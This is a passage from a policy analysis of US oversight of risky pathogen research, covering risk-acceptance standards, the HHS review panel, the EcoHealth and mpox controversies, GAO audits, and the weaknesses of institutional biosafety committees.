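One meaning is that the benefits exceed the risks. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took this standard from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of ethics for experiments on people. The Code allows a risky experiment only if its benefits to humanity are large enough and no safer method could provide them. Selgelid's ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, records that Lipsitch and colleagues admitted that such rules were written for the subjects of medical research but thought the reasoning applied to other dangerous research. This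 seems right, and bystanders arguably have a stronger claim to protection than volunteers, because they have no chance to refuse the risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby added that the fair comparison is with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, for instance in vaccine development. That standard is much harder to meet, but without it a scientist can justify almost any risk by promising a large enough benefit. However, nobody had measured the benefits. Gryphon did not estimate how likely any benefit was, so the working group concluded that Gryphon's results allowed no direct comparison of risk and benefit for a particular project.

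Another meaning is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This comes from British safety law, which expects people who create a risk to keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost far more than it was worth. Reviewers can apply this standard without estimating the total risk, by asking whether a cheap precaution is missing. Fouchier's laboratory would do well by it, with its sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine policy. However, a very dangerous experiment in an excellent laboratory can also pass, because the standard by itself sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. British regulators deal with this by treating some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them.

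The third meaning is that the risk is below a fixed ceiling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals for power plants in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. That limit is about one in two million per person per year. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. The commission also uses a benchmark of no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe core damage to a reactor. It uses the goals to guide its rules, and meeting them is not enough for a plant to get a licence.

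Applying the nuclear safety goal for neighbours to biology would be a mistake, because that goal protects the small number of people who live near a hazard, whereas a pandemic puts a tiny extra risk on everybody at once. Klotz's 16.4 expected deaths a year, shared among 7.3 billion people, come to about one chance in 450 million per person. His bird flu laboratory would therefore easily meet the goal, even though he was arguing for a ban.

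A limit on the yearly chance of causing a pandemic would make more sense, and the core damage benchmark is a closer model for it. Suppose the limit were also 1 in 10,000 per laboratory, which is lenient, since a damaged core may kill nobody. Work on transmissible bird flu would be at or above the limit on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, about 500 times below it on Klotz's, and about 3 million times below it on Fouchier's. Even with a limit for each laboratory, the total risk would grow as more laboratories took up the work.

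### A set of principles and no number

The NSABB met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its report, which proposed extra federal review for gain-of-function research of concern, the small subset of such research that could create a pandemic pathogen. The board wanted a panel above the level of the funding agency to review the work before it was funded. It also asked the government to consider covering privately funded research.

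It gave the panel eight principles. Funders should support such work only if:

1. it has passed scientific review and is likely to have a high impact
2. the pathogen could arise in nature
3. the potential benefits justify the risks
4. no equally effective method is safer
5. the scientists and institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents
6. they expect to share the results widely
7. the funding allows continued oversight
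8. the work is ethically justifiable

The third principle is the benefit standard. The fourth and fifth come close to requiring that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable. None of them sets a maximum acceptable risk. The working group considered a threshold approach but used one only to decide which projects needed extra review. It also discussed calculating expected benefits and harms, but decided that "a strict quantitative calculation is probably not possible".

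The board believed some studies should not go ahead at all, but it declined to list them, preferring principles that reviewers could apply to any proposal. A White House official told members that only some of their recommendations would translate easily into policy. The pause ended in December 2017, when, according to the review article *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the health department adopted a new framework for funding decisions.

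Part of the case for a numerical limit is that it would give outsiders more power to challenge reviewers. Reviewers asked whether the benefits justify the risks can answer either way, and an outsider can hardly show that they got it wrong. If officials had to publish an estimate and a limit, other people could check the inputs and object before the work began. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted calculations for individual experiments because the alternative was to rely on assurances that a laboratory was safe. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that absolute numbers would let officials compare biology with other industries and put the strictest precautions on the riskiest experiments without burdening everyone else. They said that the lack of such numbers had left the acceptable level of risk unresolved and distracted people from the policy questions.

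The case against a numerical limit is that nobody had the data to support one, so scientists could meet it by making optimistic assumptions. A scientist who claimed that quarantine cut the risk by a factor of 100 could meet almost any limit. Nuclear regulators have decades of records about how pumps, valves and operators fail, and even they do not rely on the numbers alone. A numerical limit would also work much better for accidents than for misuse. Gryphon could model what would happen after a theft, but the working group saw no way to estimate how likely a theft was.

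These objections defeat a simple pass mark based on applicants' own estimates, but they are weaker against a limit with standard inputs. A regulator could set a cautious infection rate and a cautious chance of spread for everyone, and let a laboratory claim a lower figure only with evidence from its own records. Scientists would then have a reason to collect the missing data. Somebody independent would still have to choose the inputs, which is why one suggestion from the public at the May 2016 meeting deserved more attention than it got. Tyler John, a bioethicist at NIH speaking for himself, proposed that scientists pay for an independent risk assessment as part of the cost of the project.

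The cheapest improvement, a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, would have helped under any of the three standards. Ritterson and Casagrande asked for one like the no-fault system that American aviation set up after a 1974 crash. Weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had nearly made the same error, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. They suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, about a thousandth of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute. The NSABB recommended that the government consider such a reporting system, but the White House guidance that followed in January 2017 did not adopt the recommendation.

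Nearly a decade later, officials still could not estimate the combined risk of the country's high-containment laboratories. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body evaluate the laboratories and work out this risk, including the risk from privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens. As of December 2025, the government had not acted on the recommendation.

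## The US health department's own panel, 2017 to 2025

In January 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked agencies to set up reviews along the lines the NSABB had proposed, in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). HHS responded by adding a panel of officials, above the level of any single funding agency, to the federal funding process. The procedure, which became known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), ended the funding pause that December.

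The panel received four projects in about seven years. According to the department, the panel judged the riskiest work in two of them unacceptable as proposed. It was therefore willing to refuse work, but it could review only projects that a funding agency chose to send it.

### From application to award

Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), a proposal went through five steps:

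1. Expert reviewers judged its scientific merit, as they do for any grant.
2. If the agency was thinking of funding it, staff decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they had to refer it to the panel. If not, it carried on through the ordinary grant process.
3. The panel assessed the project's risks, benefits and safety plan against eight criteria.
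4. The panel recommended that the agency fund the work, refuse it, or fund it with changes to the experiments or extra precautions.
5. The agency considered this advice, made its own decision, wrote any conditions into the award and reported the outcome to HHS and the White House.

The panel's advice did not bind the agency. According to HHS officials cited in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), this was because the National Security Council had concluded, while the White House guidance was being drafted, that only a funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it.

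The definition in step 2 was narrow. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. It counted as "enhanced" if it resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent (more harmful to those it infects). Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and neither did strains that scientists altered for disease surveillance or vaccine production. Gryphon's findings on seasonal flu vaccines gave HHS a good reason for the vaccine exclusion.

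The eight criteria, from sound science to ethical justification, closely followed the NSABB's eight principles of 2016. One difference was that scientists had to communicate their results "responsibly", whereas the board had expected them to share them widely. If a proposal failed any criterion, the panel had to recommend against funding it.

### Four projects

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS office that ran the panel, lists the panel's four cases in its *Research Reviews*. NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) handled all four.

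| Referred | Project | Panel's advice, according to ASPR | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Part of a network of flu research centres | Riskiest part not acceptable as proposed | Funded the rest |
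| 2024 | Not published | Riskiest part not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The first two projects had won grants in 2013, and the 2014 pause had stopped the relevant experiments. GAO compared the panel's advice on these two projects with the final awards and found that NIAID had added conditions that matched the advice, such as extra reporting.

Accounts of the third case conflict. In 2023 GAO reported that the panel had found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH had then funded a revised version without the risky work. According to ASPR, the panel had rejected that work. Either the panel rejected it or NIH was more cautious than the panel. Outsiders cannot find out which, because HHS does not publish proposals that it declines to fund.

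Four referrals is a small number compared with the amount of research NIH funded on dangerous agents. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the 15 agents and toxins covered by a separate policy on dual-use research. Most of these had no reason to go to the panel, since a study of a new anthrax drug, for example, does not create a pandemic virus. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many referrals NIH missed, but it does suggest that the panel's workload depended almost entirely on how agency staff sorted many proposals.

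### Who did the sorting

At NIAID, a programme officer, who manages grants, first flagged any proposal that might qualify. A committee of the institute's staff and leaders then decided whether to refer it. Neither had a clear test, because HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain.

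HHS and CDC officials accepted that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the criteria needed explaining.

The panel was separate from NIAID, but NIAID, which wanted the research done, decided which projects to refer. A referral could delay or end a project, and nobody outside would notice if the institute failed to make one. This could affect borderline cases even if staff acted in good faith.

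### The grant with work in Wuhan

In May 2014 NIAID awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. The grant funded research on the risk that bat coronaviruses would start infecting humans, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the department's internal watchdog, gives a chronological account of NIH's decisions. In May 2016, during the funding pause, EcoHealth sent in a progress report disclosing that the Wuhan scientists had combined parts of different bat viruses into hybrids and that more were planned. The report made NIAID staff suspect that the pause might apply. EcoHealth replied that some of the planned hybrids were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease,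 and offered to stop work and tell NIAID if any hybrid grew much better than expected. On 7 July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made those steps a condition of the grant.

The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which is highly critical of this research, obtained the staff's emails through a lawsuit. According to the group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the programme officer asked more than a dozen colleagues whether they had any concerns. One answered that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause", and several others agreed in a line or two. One of them then had second thoughts and asked whether NIH needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's containment. The staff also wondered whether the select agent rules applied, because they understood that some hybrids would contain a gene from the SARS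 virus, a listed agent. A colleague thought one gene "should be OK", and the staff let the work go ahead without asking the regulator.

U.S. Right to Know describes this as informal vetting that skipped deeper checks. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that the grant was also on the agenda of a weekly NIAID meeting on gain-of-function research on 17 June, which makes the process look a little better. More importantly, both report that NIAID relied heavily on explanations from EcoHealth, the organisation whose funding was at stake.

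In July 2018 NIAID reviewed the grant under the new framework and again decided that it did not qualify, so the HHS panel never reviewed it. NIAID did require EcoHealth to report immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain, in which case the research might need the panel's review.

NIH officials told GAO that the bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens because they had not been shown to infect humans. They also said no one expected the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people. The inspector general took no position on whether NIH was right, because that was a scientific question outside the audit's scope.

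The first part of this defence is weak. The framework defines the dangerous pathogen as the one that results from the experiment, and the starting material can be any pathogen. NIAID's procedure began by looking for research that involved a potential pandemic pathogen, a test that research can escape more easily.

The second part is stronger. The framework covered only pathogens that were *likely* to spread widely and *likely* to cause serious disease, and a careful reviewer could have doubted both. But this standard made unstudied viruses harder to refer, since it is hard to call anything likely when nobody has studied the virus. NIH officials told GAO that they had chosen growth as a warning sign because they lacked data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. That lack of data was a good reason to let the panel look at the project, and NIAID's own advice to err on the side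 of inclusion also supported referral.

After NIAID decided against referral, the safeguard was a growth limit that depended on EcoHealth to report a breach. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019, but NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it that August. NIH concluded that the report described growth above the limit, which EcoHealth should have reported at once. EcoHealth disagreed. It said that NIH had misread the results, that its 2018 report had described the same experiment, and that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit the fifth-year report.

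The HHS Office of Inspector General found no correspondence about a technical problem and agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification. But it found that NIH had never clearly defined what immediate notification required. NIH said it would define this within 90 days of the audit's publication. The office's web page for the audit lists the recommendation to do so as the only one of 15 still open.

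NIAID handled a second EcoHealth grant in much the same way in 2020. On 30 April, staff noticed a possible reference to enhanced pathogens in the application. They questioned EcoHealth and decided by 7 May that the research did not qualify, without even sending it to NIAID's own committee. They again required work to stop if certain results appeared.

The 2014 grant later became the subject of a bitter public dispute over whether it had paid for "gain-of-function research". Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID, told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition behind the pause. A House subcommittee's December 2024 report concluded that they were gain-of-function research, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Scientists at center of ‘lab leak’ concerns misled Congress*. The disagreement is partly about what the term means, since an experiment can give a virus a new trait and still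 fall outside a rule that covers only certain traits in certain viruses.

The episode shows that a funder could decide twice, largely on the applicant's word, that independent review was unnecessary. This case against the referral process does not depend on how COVID-19 began, which remains unproven. NIH told the inspector general that it did not believe the disputed experiments were connected to the pandemic, and U.S. Right to Know accepts that the viruses in the experiments it describes were too genetically different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19. HHS suspended the grant in 2024 and in 2025 barred EcoHealth and its former head, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for at least five years.

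Regulators with binding powers also depend on somebody telling them about the work. In November 2021 the CDC put hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses on the select agent list, which brought them under legal control. According to GAO, it did so after an official at a research institution voluntarily told it about planned experiments. Without that disclosure, the CDC might not have known about the work.

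### An mpox experiment at NIAID

The EcoHealth work took place outside NIH, but the second episode involved an experiment proposed by one of NIAID's own scientists, Bernard Moss. In 2022 Moss, who studied mpox (formerly called monkeypox), told *Science* that he planned to put genes from a deadlier strain of the virus into a milder one. According to GAO, the deadlier strain kills about 10% of the people it infects, while the milder one, which caused the 2022 outbreak, is rarely fatal.

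Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about the plan that October. Moss and officials at HHS and NIH insisted that the experiment was hypothetical and had never happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. In March 2024 the investigators confirmed that an NIH biosafety committee had approved it on 30 June 2015. Their interim report, quoted in *Monkeypox* by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, describes the approved project as a "bidirectional transfer of genes" between the two strains.

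HHS eventually admitted the approval but said the scientists had not done the work as envisioned (Axios, 2024). The committee's Republican staff accused the agencies of deliberately trying to deceive Congress and said the agencies had produced no documents to support their claim that the experiment did not take place (The Hill, *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*). The chairs asked for records and interviews by 8 August and threatened a subpoena (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents*, 2024).

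The accusation of deliberate deception comes from one party's staff, and confusion inside a large department could also produce false answers. The approval is not in dispute, so the agencies' earlier denials were wrong. The Federal Select Agent Program had given an approval too, in addition to the biosafety committee's. It covered a hybrid of the two strains, and the program revoked it in May 2023, during the inquiry, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Fauci’s institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media*. The proposal had therefore passed some real checks, mainly on safe handling, but no independent panel had asked whether the experiment was worth the risk.

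The gap was partly in the rules. In 2015 the funding pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, and the panel did not yet exist. After 2017, officials did not regard mpox as a potential pandemic pathogen, presumably because it does not spread easily enough. The House staff estimated that the experiment could have produced a virus that killed 10% to 15% of those infected, but the framework required high transmissibility as well as a high death rate.

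NIH was also slow to apply the framework to its own laboratories. Until September 2022, almost five years after the framework began, it did not require the committee that reviewed their dual-use research to check proposals for enhanced pandemic pathogens. For experiments like Moss's, NIH employed the scientist, ran the building, paid for the work and decided whether anyone else should review it. The House staff's recommendations included possibly requiring an independent board.

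### What the auditors asked for

In a 2023 audit, GAO compared the framework with five things that effective oversight needs: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, expertise, independence and enforcement authority. It found shortcomings in the first two and recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish information about the panel's expertise and how the panel applied the eight criteria.

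HHS kept the panel's membership secret. The panel's chair said this protected members' privacy, and officials reported that agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could have published members' qualifications without identifying them. Because it didn't, even GAO could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise.

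HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations, and said it was waiting for the NSABB's advice. As of December 2025, it had not carried out either of them.

When GAO returned to the subject in January 2026, it found that HHS agencies already collected much of the information GAO wanted made public. Twice a year they reported to the White House on their dual-use projects, the risks and the precautions. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO they did not publish their figures because no rule required it. Officials at ASPR and the CDC said they would support releasing general information about risk reviews, which they suggested could include how many projects their agencies had turned down because of risk.

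Those totals would not reveal a dangerous method or a reviewer's name, so the case for keeping them secret is weak. They would also give outsiders a first idea of whether reviewers ever refuse. HHS replied that it would ensure transparency once a new policy was in place.

### A wider definition

The government had asked the NSABB in February 2022 to review the framework, along with the older dual-use policies. The board concluded that the definition was too narrow, warning that a focus on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause reviewers to overlook research that might lead to a pandemic (National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, 2023). The virus that causes COVID-19, for example, spreads extremely well but kills only a small share of those it infects. The board's draft proposed including pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, according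 to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The board also wanted to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

These changes would have brought experiments like the mpox proposal much closer to review. They would also have sent the panel more low-risk projects, which would have taken some time from people making vaccines. The panel had only four cases in seven years, so it could probably have handled many more.

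The White House science office adopted much of this approach in May 2024, in a single policy on dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy covered pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease, so a virus no longer had to be highly lethal to be covered. It also made clear that the starting organism did not matter, which answered the weaker part of NIH's defence in the EcoHealth case. Investigators and their institutions had to screen projects first, and projects in the most dangerous class, Category 2, still went to a review above the funding agency. Some basic work stayed outside that class, such as studies of how viruses bind to human receptors, according to a compliance sheet from Texas Tech University.

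The policy still applied mainly to federally funded research, and the funding agency still made the final decision. It would have widened the range of projects that officials were supposed to refer, but people with a stake in the outcome would still have made the referrals.

Federal agencies had until May 2025 to make their procedures comply with the policy. On 5 May, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace it, before anyone could learn whether the broader definition would have sent the panel more work.

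## University biosafety committees: review by the institution that does the work

Very few projects ever reached the HHS panel. When an American scientist needs approval to alter an organism's genes, it nearly always comes from the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) of their university or company. An IBC can forbid an experiment there, which neither the NSABB nor the HHS panel could do, but it belongs to the institution that wants the work done.

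### A system built on self-government

In the early 1970s Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford found a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. In 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists warned that some of the resulting organisms might be dangerous. A 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, attended mostly by senior scientists, outlined a system of precautions. NIH issued its guidelines on engineered DNA a year later and left most reviews to committees within each institution. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) quotes the historian Susan Wright's summary that "the goal was self-governance". Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving the job to an independent commission, but the major scientific organisations campaigned against the bill and defeated it.

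People saw the conflict of interest from the start. At a packed hearing in 1976 about a planned Harvard laboratory, David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected that NIH would be policing research it funded and encouraged. Cambridge became one of the few cities to pass its own law enforcing the NIH standards.

The guidelines require at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The outside members are meant to represent the community, but many are scientists. GAO surveyed committee chairs for *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) and reported that the most common background among outside members was genetic engineering, which the chairs considered the least useful. About three-quarters of the chairs said they would keep their outside members even if the rules no longer required them.

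A committee can approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. If an institution breaks the guidelines, NIH can suspend or end its funding for this kind of research or require prior NIH approval for its projects, according to the agency's *rDNA Compliance Reminder*. These penalties are serious, but NIH rarely looks for violations. Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder". It does sometimes intervene, as at Virginia Tech, where it decided that the committee was not working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again.

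### Asking for the minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked 390 committees for their minutes. The NIH guidelines required the committees to provide them. Many refused, and some had no minutes because they had never met. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* says Hammond's group judged fewer than 5% of committees adequately open, and puts the number of committees at 439.

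NIH and the committees said that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to a press article reposted as GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). Misunderstanding could explain a refusal to share minutes, but it is a poor explanation for the cases that Hammond described to a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007). Utah State University gave its committee, at the committee's first meeting, a list of 48 projects that the committee had supposedly already approved. The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal laboratory where scientists had recreated the major genes of the 1918 flu virus, but it had not reviewed that work and apparently did not meet until March 2006.

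Hammond tried a more systematic test in 2006. He asked every registered committee for three years of minutes, picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at level 3 or above, and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants. He told Congress that he could confirm a review of every relevant grant at only 2 of the 100. The databases listed no such grants for 32 of the institutions, so the fairer figure is 2 out of 68. At 27 of those 68, the minutes showed no review of any relevant grant.

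Some committees may have reviewed a project even though their minutes don't show it, because nearly three-quarters of these institutions did not routinely name the organisms in their minutes. Hammond was also a campaigner looking for failures. But his test does show that an outsider could not tell a working committee from one that existed only on paper. NIH probably could not either, because it routinely collected little beyond members' names and CVs.

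Hammond made about 150 complaints to NIH and found no case in which it had suspended an institution's funding. One complaint led the Venter Institute, a genomics centre in Maryland, to admit that its committee had failed to review nine projects. NIH confirmed that the committee had reviewed them after the fact, thanked the institute and closed the case. According to Hammond, NIH announced a month later that one of the scientists responsible was joining the NSABB. He also complained about 40 companies that would not share their minutes. Eight then produced some minutes, but 17 withdrew their committees from NIH's register, which they could do because they had joined it voluntarily.

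Researchers who surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found similar problems, according to Undark. Many of the committees that replied were breaking NIH's rules by not training their members or by letting projects through without input from the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments reached the committee. The surveys probably understate the problems, since a committee that never meets is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

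The staff who support the committees are often stretched too. Gillum and Vogel (2022) write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that biosafety jobs are often badly paid and have high turnover. Scientists cannot charge biosafety staff to a project's federal grant, so universities must find the money elsewhere.

### How often committees refuse

For its 1987 survey, GAO wrote to the chairs of all 312 registered committees, promised them confidentiality and received 261 replies. It asked how often in the previous year they had denied approval to a proposal involving engineered DNA. Among the public institutions that answered, 93% said "rarely if ever" and 7% said some of the time. Among companies, 98% said rarely if ever.

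As at the FDA, the committees may have refused almost nothing because they rubber-stamped proposals or because the proposals were safe, and other answers in the survey support both explanations. About 80% of public committees approved most proposals without changes, and a similar share had hardly ever asked for stricter containment than the guidelines specified. But NIH had already exempted most of the low-risk work it once covered, and many scientists thought the technique posed little danger. The most damning figure is that a quarter of the public committees had not held a single full meeting about engineered DNA in two years.

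The survey also shows how much the system depends on scientists reporting their own work. More than a third of the chairs at public institutions thought it at least somewhat likely that work needing approval was going on without their knowledge. At Montana State University that year, a plant scientist named Gary Strobel injected altered bacteria into 14 elm trees to see whether they would fight Dutch elm disease, and wrote to the committee almost a month later. The chair had already asked every department about such work, and Strobel had not answered. The university's president reprimanded him. The committee eventually concluded that the NIH guidelines probably did not apply to the experiment, though federal pesticide rules did.

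### A fake study gets through

GAO ran a much more direct test on a different kind of committee, the institutional review boards that approve medical research on people. Some of these boards are commercial firms that charge for reviews. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO investigators had made up a device to help women heal after surgery, a company to make it, and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence. The device matched several of the government's examples of high-risk products. The investigators sent a study of the device to three commercial boards, chosen because their initial paperwork looked light.

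Coast IRB, a board that reviews research on human subjects, unanimously approved a proposed study of a medical device after minor edits and recorded that the device was "probably very safe". Two other boards rejected the same proposal. An employee of one called it "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing they had ever seen there. Coast's members had not checked the false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, which a search of the agency's online database would have exposed. Coast had approved all 356 studies submitted to it in the previous five years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*.

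GAO also set up a fake review board. HHS registered it, then approved a formal assurance in which a fictitious company promised to follow the rules and named the fake board as its reviewer. HHS officials said they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

GAO's test is weak evidence of whether a university biosafety committee would spot a fraud. GAO did everything by email and fax, whereas a biosafety committee usually knows the scientist and can send someone to look at the laboratory. GAO also tested only three boards, which it did not choose at random.

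The comparison with Coast applies better to biosafety committees for hire. In 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 of these committees, mostly for firms and clinics testing gene therapies and similar treatments. One company charged about $6,000 a year, and another, Advarra, aimed to finish a review within six business days. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra told Undark that members' pay does not depend on the decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin the company's reputation. Coast had the same incentive to protect its reputation and still approved everything. But the two boards that rejected GAO's study turned away a paying customer, so boards that charge fees can still say no.

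### Boston University's hybrid virus

The committee in the best-known recent dispute, at Boston University, was diligent. In October 2022 scientists there posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus made people less ill than the original strain. They had added Omicron's spike protein to the original virus and infected mice with the hybrid in a level 3 laboratory. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. The *Daily Mail* reported that the university had made a deadly new strain with an 80% kill rate. The university replied that it had made the virus less dangerous.

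The university's committee had approved the hybrid earlier that year, after a subcommittee on dual-use research reviewed it. In *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* (Branswell, 2022), the laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said the Boston Public Health Commission had also approved the work. He said the university had not cleared it with NIH because the university was paying for the work itself. NIH's infectious disease institute had not known about the hybrid. One of its officials, Emily Erbelding, said the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency first.

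The paper had thanked NIH for five grants. When NIH asked why, the university answered that two had paid for shared equipment and that its scientists had cited the other three by mistake, according to *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*, an article in The Brink, the university's news site. The university had a decent case under the rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the guidance, part of what Corley called "a murky world", was vague about what scientists must disclose once they have a grant, and that officials did not generally apply it to experiments conceived later.

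But it makes little sense to choose which experiments get a second review by who funds them. If the same people had made the same virus in the same building with NIH money, somebody at NIH would have had to ask whether the HHS panel should review it. The panel might well have said yes to the experiment. FDA scientists had made similar hybrids that year, and the agency's internal reviewers had decided that the work did not need to go to the panel.

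Boston University's *November 15, 2022 Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that the university's committee reviewed the project again and voted 17 to 0 to let it continue, with conditions such as recording the staff's vaccinations. The dual-use subcommittee had decided that the work was neither dual-use research of concern nor gain-of-function, because the hybrids were less harmful than the viruses they came from. They were less harmful than the original strain, but the published mouse results show they were more harmful than Omicron. The conclusion may still be defensible, since neither parent strain was then circulating widely and vaccines protected against both. But the reasoning in the minutes is weaker than the unanimous vote suggests, and an outside reviewer might have questioned it.

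The same minutes also show that a committee can read applications closely and still approve them unanimously, which a count of refusals would miss. The committee approved at least six other items that day by the same 17 to 0 vote. It told a team handling human blood to move from biosafety level 1 to level 2. It asked another team whether its staff understood the risks of a gene-editing method, and told it to correct the spelling of "initiation".

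### What a city can add

Boston and Cambridge require anyone working with engineered DNA to have a biosafety committee, whoever pays for the research. In Boston, all work at biosafety level 3 or 4 also needs approval from an independent committee convened by the city's health commission, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the highest-risk projects. By 2022 it had never raised any. The rules also require the university's committee to hold a public meeting each year. Boston University's *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) list someone from the health commission as present.

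So for the hybrid virus, the city was the only reviewer outside the university. Its legal power applied regardless of who funded the work. It is less clear what the city had reviewed. According to a spokesperson cited in CBS News's *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*, the commission had approved a protocol the scientists submitted in March 2020, more than a year and a half before Omicron was identified. After the research made headlines, the commission checked whether the scientists had followed that application. Even a binding licence is limited by the rule on when scientists must apply for a new one.

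Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at the university, doubted that the city's rules made anyone safer and said that the delays could frustrate scientists. The city's Leon Bethune replied that its inspections gave a local assurance that federal oversight could not. Neither offered data, but Hammond's survey slightly supports the city's side. Only two of the 20 biggest independent American biotechnology companies had a registered committee and shared its minutes, and both were in Cambridge, where the law required it.

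### Colleagues judging colleagues

The best argument for local review is that the reviewers know the place. They can find out whether the safety cabinet has a current certificate and whether the new technician has had the training. They can also talk to the scientist before the proposal is final, when changes are easier to make. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, thinks institutions have good reason to keep their committees strong, because a serious accident would do them great harm.

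Openness can build trust too. Sam Lipson, who chairs Cambridge's biosafety committee, met two people who had put flyers on cars warning, wrongly, of bioweapons research nearby. He explained how the city regulated laboratories and invited them to join a committee. They declined, and he never heard from them again.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks the system has a built-in conflict of interest, because the institution that will do the research and receive the grant also judges the research. He has sat on his own university's committee for 20 years and says it works well, but he wants an independent agency with legal powers to monitor the whole system. Committee members can also face personal pressure. Zach Adelman became chair of Virginia Tech's committee after NIH's intervention, while he was still seeking tenure, which depends on the approval of senior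 colleagues. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their proposals were not good enough, and the conversations could become confrontational. Adelman concluded that committees can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university, though many will not have both.

Johnson's argument about self-interest is correct but incomplete. A university gets its grant money now, while a serious accident will probably never happen, and if one started a pandemic, nearly all of the victims would be strangers. A university therefore has a much stronger incentive to prevent needle injuries than to prevent pandemics. That suggests local committees should keep judging whether a laboratory can do the work safely, which they are good at, and somebody else should decide whether anyone should do the work at all. The July 2026 federal policy goes only part of the way toward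 that division, since it also tells universities to set up their own institutional review entities for dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Minutes online, and a wider draft

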